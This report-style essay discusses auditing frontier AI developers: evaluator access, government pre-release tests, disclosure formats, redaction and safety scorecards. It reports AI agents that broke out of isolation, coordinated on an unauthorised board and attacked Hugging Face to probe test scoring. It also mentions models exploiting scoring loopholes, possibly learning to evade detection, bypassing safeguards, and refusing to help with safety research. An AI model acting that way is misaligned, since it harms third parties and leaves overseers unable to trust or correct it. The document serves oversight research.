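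OpenAI gave METR good access to the model, providing the final version, a "railfree" version and the model's unedited reasoning. OpenAI also answered a questionnaire about its safety claims. In return, its communications and legal teams had to approve METR's account. METR said it had changed no conclusions as a result. It also warned that OpenAI could legally have blocked any conclusion about risk that depended on confidential information, so the public should not treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight.

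METR was somewhat reassured that OpenAI had noticed and reported so much bad behaviour, because this suggested that the company would also notice something worse. If later models showed far less misbehaviour, METR might become more worried, since the models could have learned to avoid detection. Opus 5.5's 85% fall could mean that the model misbehaves less or that it has learned to avoid detection. METR argues that an assessor can't determine which is true through traditional testing before release, and would need deep access to the company's internal systems.

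METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* proposes that kind of work. Assessors would study a developer's internal incidents and ask whether training might be hiding evidence of worse ones. They would also examine whether AI agents inside the company could do serious harm without being caught. The same page lists 15 evaluations of models, 12 of them in partnership with a developer. The other three, done without any company involvement, all cover models from DeepSeek or Qwen, whose weights anyone can download. For models that a company keeps on its own computers, METR has mostly depended on the company's cooperation.

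### Government tests before release

The UK AI Security Institute often tests models before their public release. In November 2024, it and its American counterpart published a joint evaluation of an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The evaluation covered biology, hacking, software development and safeguards. Both institutes found that publicly known tricks usually got round the safeguards they tested, but cautioned that their time and resources were limited.

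The more recent *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026) addresses the same kind of claim as Anthropic's risk report. The institute examined whether four models, including a pre-release version of Claude Opus 4.5, would sabotage AI safety research while working as coding assistants inside an AI company. It found no confirmed sabotage, although the pre-release Opus 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 often refused to help with the research.

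To address evaluation awareness, the researchers built a simulated workplace and checked whether the models could distinguish it from records of real use. None could do so reliably, although the Claude models could often tell a test from real use when asked. The institute acknowledged that its scenarios covered only some of the ways a model might sabotage research. The 3/n formula also applies to a result of "no confirmed sabotage", so readers need the number of independent runs to know what rate of sabotage the result rules out.

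Government testers, like other testers, may examine a different version of a model from the one released. OpenAI changed GPT-5.5's safeguards after the institute had found a way to bypass them, so that finding may not apply to the version that customers received.

### Three reports on one incident

OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in an attack that lasted from 11 to 13 July 2026. OpenAI, METR and Redwood Research each reported on it afterwards. Hugging Face's disclosure on 16 July was the first public sign of a serious failure in an internal test, and OpenAI found on 20 July that its own agents had probably carried out the attack. An assessor who relied only on the summaries that OpenAI's testing team prepared in that first week might have seen nothing wrong.

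All three reports appeared on 26 August. METR found that about 1,200 agents, which were supposed to work in isolation, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised board. About 700 of them joined the attack. METR concluded that the agents were mainly trying to find out how the test's scoring worked, not to steal the answers. A developer that only hid the answers better would therefore leave the scoring system as a target.

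The three outside researchers had six days, so to read everything themselves, each would have had to get through nearly 3,900 messages and files a day, or about eight a minute over an eight-hour day. This explains why they left so much of the analysis to error-prone AI agents.

Sampling could have made that analysis more trustworthy. If an AI agent labels 70,000 messages, a person can check 300 of them at random. If they find no errors, they can be 95% confident that the agent's error rate is below about 1%. If they find 30, roughly one label in ten is wrong. A theory of why hundreds of agents acted together is harder to check than labels, because someone has to read long exchanges in order.

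The agreement between the reports is also weaker evidence than it looks, because OpenAI's staff and the outsiders probably worked largely from the same OpenAI logs. Any gap in those logs would affect every account in the same way. Hugging Face's servers hold a separate record of what reached them. Comparing that record with OpenAI's logs would be the best available check on whether the logs are complete, though it would miss messages that agents sent each other within OpenAI.

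The outsiders had less reason than OpenAI to choose a flattering explanation, and readers could compare their account with the company's.

### STREAM, a reporting standard

Much of an assessor's time goes into finding out what a developer did. McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) tried to reduce that work with *STREAM*, a standard for reporting tests of whether a model can help with chemical or biological weapons. They consulted 23 experts from governments, universities, civil society and AI companies, and supplied a three-page template. The standard asks for information under six headings:

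- what threat the test represents, and how the test relates to it
- how the developer built the test, graded the answers and calculated the score
- how testers tried to get the best performance out of the model
- the results, with a measure of uncertainty
- how people, or another suitable comparison, performed on the same test
- how the developer got from the results to its conclusion

Opus 5.5's card shows why these details are useful. Anthropic treats the model as able to help with existing kinds of chemical and biological weapons, a level it calls CB-1, but not with new ones, which it calls CB-2. Anthropic says Opus 5.5 "did not improve on several of the weaknesses" that had kept Claude Mythos 5.1 out of CB-2, which leaves open whether Opus 5.5 improved on the others. A reader using STREAM's headings would look for each test, both models' scores and the size of the error, and then for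 an explanation of why the remaining weaknesses were enough to justify the decision.

The human comparison is often the most informative item. If a system card reported only that Opus 5.5 scored 60% on questions about laboratory problems, a reader could not tell whether to worry. If it added that experts with internet access scored 40% on the same questions, the result would be alarming, at least for the knowledge the questions covered, though the model could still lack practical laboratory skill.

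STREAM covers only what developers report, so a developer could complete the whole template with false figures or leave out an entire test. A completed template would still give an assessor specific statements to check, such as the number of runs and the graders' qualifications. STREAM's first version concentrates on benchmarks, so it is a poor fit for trials in which people attempt laboratory tasks with a model's help.

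### Whether the science is ready for certification

In 2024 Apollo Research argued in *We Need a Science of Evals* that tests of AI models were too immature for companies and governments to rely on them as heavily as they were starting to. A small change in the wording of a question can change a model's score, and testers often can't say how well a test predicts behaviour in real use. Certification would make these weaknesses worse if assessors reported an uncertain measurement as a pass.

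The measurements have not obviously become easier since then. METR's result for GPT-5.6 Sol would have passed or failed a 50-hour limit depending on how cheating was treated. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues wrote in the title of their November 2026 paper, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". Certifiers normally rely on tests that stay useful for years, but a test can stop being useful for frontier models within months.

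Supporters of procedural audits can accept all of this, because they only want an auditor to check whether the developer did what it said it did. For Opus 5.5, an auditor could already check whether:

- the counts behind the 85% are correct
- the production safeguards were off during the agent tests
- Anthropic's edits changed any of METR's conclusions
- the company completed its internal review before its staff used the model

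Each question has a right answer, which the company's records should contain. A procedural audit could also find mistakes like the one about training data in the Opus 4.5 card.

However, a company can make the right decision through a flawed process. The blogger thezvi, in *Claude Opus 4.6*, thought that Anthropic was right to release the model but that the process behind the decision was "breaking down" and was not on track to give the right answer reliably for Opus 5. An auditor might find the opposite at another company, where staff followed every step but released a model they should have held back. PIP's certifier likewise found the company's paperwork in order, although its breast implants contained unapproved silicone.

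A deeper objection is that procedure and science are harder to separate than the supporters suggest. To confirm that Anthropic counted attempts to cross a boundary correctly, an auditor has to decide what counts as an attempt, and METR's three time horizons resulted from the same kind of decision. The auditor can avoid that decision by applying the developer's definition and printing it beside the result. This makes the audit feasible, but its conclusion is narrower than most readers will assume. The Italian headline about Opus 5.5 suggests how quickly "tested" is taken to mean "approved".

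The case for waiting is weak for the counts, methods and dates in a system card. Bad measurements are a reason to check how a company produced them, and developers that expect an audit would have to keep the test plans and run logs that researchers also need to do better science. The sceptics are right for now about judgements such as "low". An expert can point out weaknesses in the argument, as METR did with Opus 4.6, but no accreditation body could yet test whether that expert's judgement is more reliable than anyone else's.

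## Turning an assessor's findings into usable information

An auditor might discover that Larch's developer left four bad test runs out of its system card. Reporting this accurately does some good only if it changes what somebody does, and accuracy alone doesn't guarantee that. A regulator might investigate, or a hospital might buy a different model. The developer might start reporting all its runs because it expects one of those reactions.

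### Information that fits a decision

*Full Disclosure* (Fung, Graham and Weil, 2007) analysed eighteen policies that make organisations publish information, such as company accounts and nutrition labels. The information was often incomplete, incomprehensible or irrelevant to its intended users. *Targeting Transparency* (Weil, Graham and Fung, 2013) describes a successful policy as an "action cycle". People have to see the information, understand it and use it to make a choice. The organisation then has to notice that people's choices have changed and respond in a way that serves the policy's purpose.

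A fuel-economy label works this way if car buyers read it in the showroom, some of them choose a more efficient car, and manufacturers respond to the lost sales. Organisations sometimes respond before anyone has made a choice. Weil and colleagues mention chemical companies that cut toxic pollution when they had to disclose it, before the public or press had reacted.

They also say governments should consider a different policy if nobody agrees on how to measure the risk, nobody can explain it clearly, or the responsible agency can't run the system. All three are problems for frontier AI, at least for judgements such as "low" risk. Disclosure is more promising for narrower findings that an auditor can establish from records.

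### Four readers of one audit

Suppose an auditor reports that Larch's developer correctly calculated the model's 97% refusal rate, that four earlier runs scored between 88% and 93%, and that the developer skipped a promised review of how its own engineers use the model.

To decide whether the omission of the four runs deserves an investigation, a regulator needs their dates, the name of whoever decided to leave them out, and a list of the records the developer refused to provide. An overall verdict would help very little, but with those details the regulator could write a precise demand for documents the same week.

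A hospital that wants Larch to draft letters to patients may care less about viruses than about whether Larch invents dosages. It also needs to know whether the findings apply to the version it would buy. Brundage and colleagues propose that audit findings carry explicit conditions and expire automatically when those conditions no longer hold. The hospital could write this into its contract and require the supplier to tell it when an update invalidates a finding. Brundage and colleagues also want governments to require audits of the AI they buy, so that officials consider the audit in purchasing decisions they already have to make.

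An insurer needs to estimate how often Larch will cause a claim and how much each claim will cost. An assessor's opinion that the developer followed its framework provides neither number. The insurer could still use individual findings by charging more or refusing cover when a particular safeguard is missing, as fire insurers do when a building lacks sprinklers.

Journalists need something they can explain quickly and check. The four runs would make a good story if the audit report gave their scores beside the published one. A reporter would also want last year's audit, to see whether the developer had done this before. Weil and colleagues expect third parties such as campaign groups to explain complex disclosures to the public, but warn that these groups may have aims of their own.

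The audit is least useful to members of the public in their role as customers. A diner who avoids a dirty restaurant also avoids the food poisoning, but someone who stops using Larch is still just as exposed to an epidemic that another user causes. Consumer choice can therefore put pressure on developers over bad medical advice or leaks of private conversations, but it is a poor way to control catastrophic risks. People can act on those risks mainly as voters, or by supporting organisations that read the reports for them.

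### What each format keeps and loses

| Format | What it keeps | What it loses | Who could use it most easily |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signed opinion | A clear conclusion and the name of the person responsible for it | How serious each failure was, and how close the decision was | A buyer whose contract requires an audit |
| List of deviations | Each broken commitment, with the reason | How well the company did otherwise, and whether its commitments were strict enough | A regulator |
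| Graded score | An order of merit that anyone can grasp | The reasons, and any serious weakness that strengths elsewhere offset | Journalists and the public |
| Redacted report | Most of the method and reasoning | Whatever the person with the black pen removed | Specialists |
| Machine-readable data | Individual results that software can compare across companies and years | The judgement needed to interpret them | Researchers, insurers and large buyers |

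An auditor could publish several of these together at little extra cost, because the same working papers support all of them. But if the opinion comes first and the deviations don't appear until page 60, most readers will learn only the opinion.

Machine-readable data is the least familiar of these formats in audit law. The Illinois General Assembly's *Amendment to Senate Bill 315* (2026), filed in May, would require developers to publish summaries of their risk assessments in a machine-readable format, "to facilitate verification of model claims". It doesn't specify common fields, so one developer's file might contain "refusal rate: 97" and another's a paragraph of prose. Software could read both but not compare them. The requirement also covers only the developer's summaries, so an auditor could deliver its findings as a scanned document.

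A useful record of Larch's virus test would include the versions of the model and the test, the number of runs (including discarded ones), the scoring rule, and the date or event after which the result no longer applies. An outsider could then at least notice that a rival's 98% score came from an easier test.

### Restaurant grades in Los Angeles

Much of the optimism about simple grades comes from restaurant inspections. In November 1997 a Los Angeles television station broadcast hidden-camera footage of filthy restaurant kitchens. Within a month the county had voted to make restaurants display a letter grade from their hygiene inspection in the window. The rule took effect on 16 January 1998, but each city in the county could decide when to adopt it.

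Jin and Leslie, in *The Effect of Information on Product Quality*, combined inspection records with confidential sales-tax data for 13,544 restaurants and with hospital admissions across California. They reported three effects:

- Inspection scores rose by about 5%.
- Restaurants with an A earned about 5% more than those with a B. Before the grades, revenue had not responded to hygiene scores at all.
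- Hospital admissions for food-related illness fell by about 20%.

Jin and Leslie relied heavily on the last result, the fall in illness, to argue that kitchens had become cleaner. Higher scores alone were not enough to show this, because inspectors might have become more lenient once a bad grade could hurt a business.

In 2019, Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader retested that result in *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading*. They extended the hospital data from five years to 26 and added laboratory-confirmed illnesses, which are far more numerous than admissions. The longer series showed that one of California's largest salmonella outbreaks, linked to contaminated eggs, had hit the south of the state a few years before grading began. Illness was already falling when the grades were introduced. Between 1997 and 1999, the salmonella rate fell by 41% in Los Angeles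 County and by 46% in neighbouring Orange County, which did not grade its restaurants.

Ho and colleagues then ran the original analysis on the other southern counties, as if those counties had introduced grades in 1998, and found almost the same "effect" there.

They also found a fault in the equation. The idea behind the study was to compare food-related illness (F) in Los Angeles with the same illness elsewhere, and then subtract the corresponding difference for other digestive illness (D), which restaurant hygiene shouldn't affect:

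effect = (change in F in Los Angeles − change in F elsewhere) − (change in D in Los Angeles − change in D elsewhere)

In logarithms, F fell by 0.19 both in Los Angeles and in the rest of southern California, while D rose by 0.08 in Los Angeles and 0.09 in the rest of the region. The effect is therefore about zero. But the original equation used a single trend for both kinds of illness in the comparison area, roughly the average of F's fall and D's rise. This made Los Angeles look unusual on both counts, and on the same southern data it produced a spurious effect of −0.28, or a 24% fall in illness.

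The estimate also depends on the comparison area. Correcting the equation shrinks the estimated effect but doesn't eliminate it when the comparison is the whole of California. In their reply, Jin and Leslie (2019) stand by the decline relative to central and northern California. They accept that it is insignificant relative to the rest of southern California, and suggest that the grades may have improved hygiene in nearby counties too, which could happen if restaurant chains raised their standards across the region. The outbreak is the better explanation, because it would be odd for the grades to have had at least as much effect in Orange County as in Los Angeles, and Ho and colleagues found no significant sign of such spillovers.

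Ho and colleagues did not re-examine the effects on scores or revenue, so there is still good evidence that diners paid attention to the grades. *Digitizing Disclosure*, a study run with the city of San Francisco and the review website Yelp, also found that diners responded to hygiene scores. Posting the scores online reduced people's intention to buy from low-scoring restaurants by 12%, relative to higher-scoring ones. A warning shown only for the worst restaurants reduced it by a further 9%, and restaurants that had received one warning became less likely to get another. The city's inspectors had the same information before and after, so these effects came from how it was presented.

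Restaurant grades may not prevent illness, and inspectors can make them less reliable. The Transparency Policy Project at Harvard, which Fung, Graham and Weil run, reports some evidence that inspectors grew more lenient over time, as well as grade inflation in San Diego and inconsistent scoring in New York. Nearly 30 jurisdictions had adopted restaurant grades by 2019, and officials or commentators cited the 20% fall in illness in 61% of the debates that Ho and colleagues identified. *Full Disclosure* also treated the Los Angeles grades as a model. Its account of why people use some disclosures and ignore others remains plausible, but the Los Angeles grades can no longer serve as its best example of a simple grade improving public health.

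A grade for AI developers could fail in the same way. Developers would have good reason to seek an A, and their scores might rise because they had improved their safeguards, because they had learned what graders like, or because graders had become more lenient. Researchers could eventually check crash-test stars against injuries and restaurant grades against hospital records. No comparable outcome data exist for catastrophic risks from AI, so the grader would have to publish enough detail for others to check the grading. Ho's *Fudging the nudge* recommends this for restaurants, arguing that detailed inspection data lets outsiders examine how well a grading system works.

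Partial measures can also do harm. When hospitals had to publish results for heart surgery, some became reluctant to operate on the sickest patients, who were likely to worsen their figures. A developer graded on its published test results might similarly stop running the tests most likely to produce bad results.

### What readers take an opinion to mean

Accountants use the term "expectation gap" for the difference between what the public expects from an audit and what auditors actually do. A clean opinion on a company's accounts means the auditor has reasonable assurance that they contain no material misstatement. Many people take it to mean that the company is honest and in good health, but a company that is badly run and in decline can still publish accurate accounts.

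The accounting researcher Brenda Porter surveyed auditors and the public in New Zealand and divided the gap into three parts in a 1993 paper. She attributed 50% of it to duties that people could reasonably expect of auditors but that the profession's standards didn't require. Another 34% came from unreasonable expectations, and 16% from auditors who fell short of existing standards. The shares come from one country more than thirty years ago, but the division is useful because each part needs a different remedy. An audit of Larch's developer under the Illinois law could disappoint people in all of these ways:

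| What a reader expects | Why the audit disappoints | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| The auditor judged whether the developer's danger threshold was strict enough | The law doesn't require it | Change the law or the auditing standard |
| Larch will never help anyone to make a virus | No audit could promise this | Explain the conclusion better |
| The auditor noticed the skipped review, which the records clearly showed | The auditor was careless | Supervise auditors |

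Auditors tend to respond to criticism by promising to educate the public, which by Porter's figures would address about a third of the problem.

Better wording would still help, because people may take an opinion that Larch's developer has "substantially complied" to mean that Larch is safe. The auditor could begin with what it did not assess, for example: "We did not assess whether Larch is safe, only whether the company kept its promises." A journalist with twenty minutes will probably see that on the first page but miss it in an appendix.

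Nobody should assume that such a sentence works without testing it. *What do consumers learn from regulator ratings?* (Kim and Martin, 2021) points out how little researchers know about that question. Before settling on a format, a regulator could show a draft summary to 200 business buyers and ask what they learned from it about Larch. If 60 of them answered that the state had certified the model as safe, the summary would need rewriting.

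### Who decides what to black out

In Illinois, the developer redacts its own audit report, and officials ordinarily see only the redacted copy. The Attorney General could challenge an excessive redaction in court, but would have to argue about a passage the state had never read. The auditor knows what the passage says, but the developer can require the auditor to keep it confidential. The redaction clause gives neither the Attorney General nor the auditor a procedure for objecting. If the auditor's working papers reach the state, the May amendment exempts them from public records requests, so journalists couldn't use the papers to find out what was redacted.

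The EU's Digital Services Act handles this better. A platform may remove confidential information from the public version of its audit, but it must send the complete report to the Commission and its national regulator, along with its reasons for the removals. The regulator can compare the two versions and ask the platform why it treated a damaging paragraph as a trade secret.

A small redaction can change the meaning of a finding. Suppose an auditor wrote that Larch's developer "omitted four runs of the virus test, two of which crossed its danger threshold". If the developer blacked out everything after "omitted four runs", readers could not tell whether the omission was serious. The auditor could instead write a public version that says, "The company omitted several test runs, and including them would have changed our conclusion." This would give regulators and buyers the information they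 most need without revealing anything about viruses.

The auditor should write the public summary, sign both the summary and the full report, and state whether the redactions affect its conclusions. METR came close to this when it read Anthropic's sabotage report with and without redactions.

Brundage and colleagues favour a two-tier system in which boards, executives and in some cases regulators receive the full report and everyone else gets a summary or redacted version. Besides protecting secrets, confidentiality may encourage engineers to speak more openly and auditors to criticise a client more bluntly. However, the public has to trust the people who see the full report to act on it.

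A rule from American financial regulation could limit that trust. The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) inspects the firms that audit listed companies. It keeps its criticisms of a firm's quality controls confidential for twelve months, then publishes them if the firm has not dealt with them. A similar rule would suit poor record-keeping or a skipped review at Larch's developer, since the company could avoid embarrassment only by fixing the problem. It would suit a working method of bypassing Larch's refusals less well, because publishing the method would help attackers. In that case, the regulator could announce only that a serious weakness remained unfixed.

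### Scorecards of AI developers

Several organisations already condense developers' disclosures. The best-known result is probably the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), which in July graded nine companies on 37 indicators in six areas. The institute collected public documents, news reports and benchmark results, and sent the companies a questionnaire. Seven experts then graded each company in each area, deciding for themselves how to weight the indicators. The institute averaged their grades and kept the individual ones confidential.

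The institute wants to put reputational pressure on companies by making their safety practices "visible and comparable". There are signs that companies care. *AI Company Safety Practices Fall Short of Public Commitments* (Cumming, 2025) reports that five companies took part in the survey for the first time in the December 2025 edition. However, answering the questionnaire is one of the indicators, so a company can improve its grade a little just by replying. The prospect of a poor grade also did not stop the leading companies from weakening their promises to pause development.

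The letter grades exaggerate small differences. OpenAI fell from a C+ to a C with a score of 2.28, just below the 2.3 needed for a C+. If all seven experts graded all six areas and every grade counted equally, raising one of the 42 grades by one step would add about 0.007 to the average, so three such changes would have restored the C+. A headline about OpenAI's "falling grade" could therefore reflect a difference of opinion among a few experts, and readers can't check because they don't see the individual grades.

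Most of the index measures policies and publications, and only four of its 37 indicators are safety benchmark scores. Another indicator is whether the company endorsed an October 2025 statement on superintelligence organised by the Future of Life Institute, so the index partly measures agreement with its publisher. Mistral came last and didn't answer the questionnaire. It told AFP that the index's framework doesn't suit its approach of releasing models that anyone can download, according to NDTV's *Global AI Firms Lag On Safety Measures, Report Warns*. That objection might apply to some indicators, but it doesn't explain why Mistral has no full safety framework.

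The index is still useful. A journalist or legislator can use its dozens of pages of grading sheets to find out which companies protect whistleblowers without reading nine sets of policies. But the grades can't show whether Larch's developer followed its policy, because nobody at the institute saw the company's records. eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) rightly warns buyers that the scores don't certify how safely a model performs in use.

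A newer scorecard, Gray Swan's Frontier Hazard Tracker, measures behaviour instead. The security company runs 17 benchmarks on leading models and publishes the results, according to iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*. Google's results show why a single grade for a company can mislead. Its Gemini 3.8 Flash exploited loopholes to get a better score in 62.8% of cases, compared with 0.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra. But Google's Gemini 4 Argon ranked first at resisting hidden malicious instructions, with attackers succeeding only 2.3% of the time within 15 attempts. A business whose agents read emails from strangers would care most about the second result, which an average of the two would obscure.

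Gray Swan says it pays for these public evaluations itself and controls the findings. It is developing other benchmarks with Nvidia, but Nvidia's model did worst at resisting hidden instructions, so the partnership does not appear to have led to a favorable result. The tracker has the same limits as other outside tests. The loophole test also has only 25 scenarios, so a rate of 0.8% must come from repeating them, and a model might behave differently in scenarios that were not tested.

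Audits could fill gaps in both scorecards. If auditors reported in a common format whether each developer kept each commitment, the Future of Life Institute could replace some of its experts' impressions with findings from inside the companies, and Gray Swan could check whether the model version it tested was the one the auditor examined.

### Whether regulators can use the reports

Reading audit reports takes a regulator much less time than following them up. The first 19 audits under the Digital Services Act came to almost 3,000 pages, which one person could read in a few weeks.

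Suppose eight developers each send Illinois an audit that lists five deviations. If an official needs 80 hours to question the company about each one, all 40 will take 3,200 hours, or about a year's work for two people. If a proper investigation takes 800 hours, those two people could complete only four in that year and would have to choose which. They would choose better if auditors ranked deviations by their possible consequences and said which ones they couldn't fully explain.

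Illinois gives this work to its emergency management agency and its Attorney General, neither of which has specialised in frontier AI. The May amendment requires both to review reports of serious incidents, but its audit provisions don't require them to review audits, so an underfunded agency could legally file audits unread. In California, audits go to the company, and the agency's cost estimate for the auditor registry covered supervising auditors but not acting on their findings. New York is setting up a dedicated office within its financial regulator, which has long experience of examining companies, but its law doesn't require any audits.

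The EU has more staff. The Commission said in 2025 that its AI Office had more than 125, including lawyers, economists and technical specialists. That figure predates the office's enforcement powers, and many of the staff work on funding research or encouraging businesses to adopt AI. FTI's team spent more than five months auditing just one company, X. The AI Office could probably examine one or two developers in depth at a time, but would have to rely on outside evaluators' reports for most of the others.

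A regulator that can't repeat an auditor's work can still check a sample of it. Brundage and colleagues recommend an "auditor of auditors" modelled on the PCAOB, which would have its standards approved by the government and could revoke an auditor's accreditation. If such a body picked two of the eight Illinois audits at random each year and reviewed their working papers, every auditor would know that someone competent might read its file. Illinois would have to change its law to give the body the unredacted reports.
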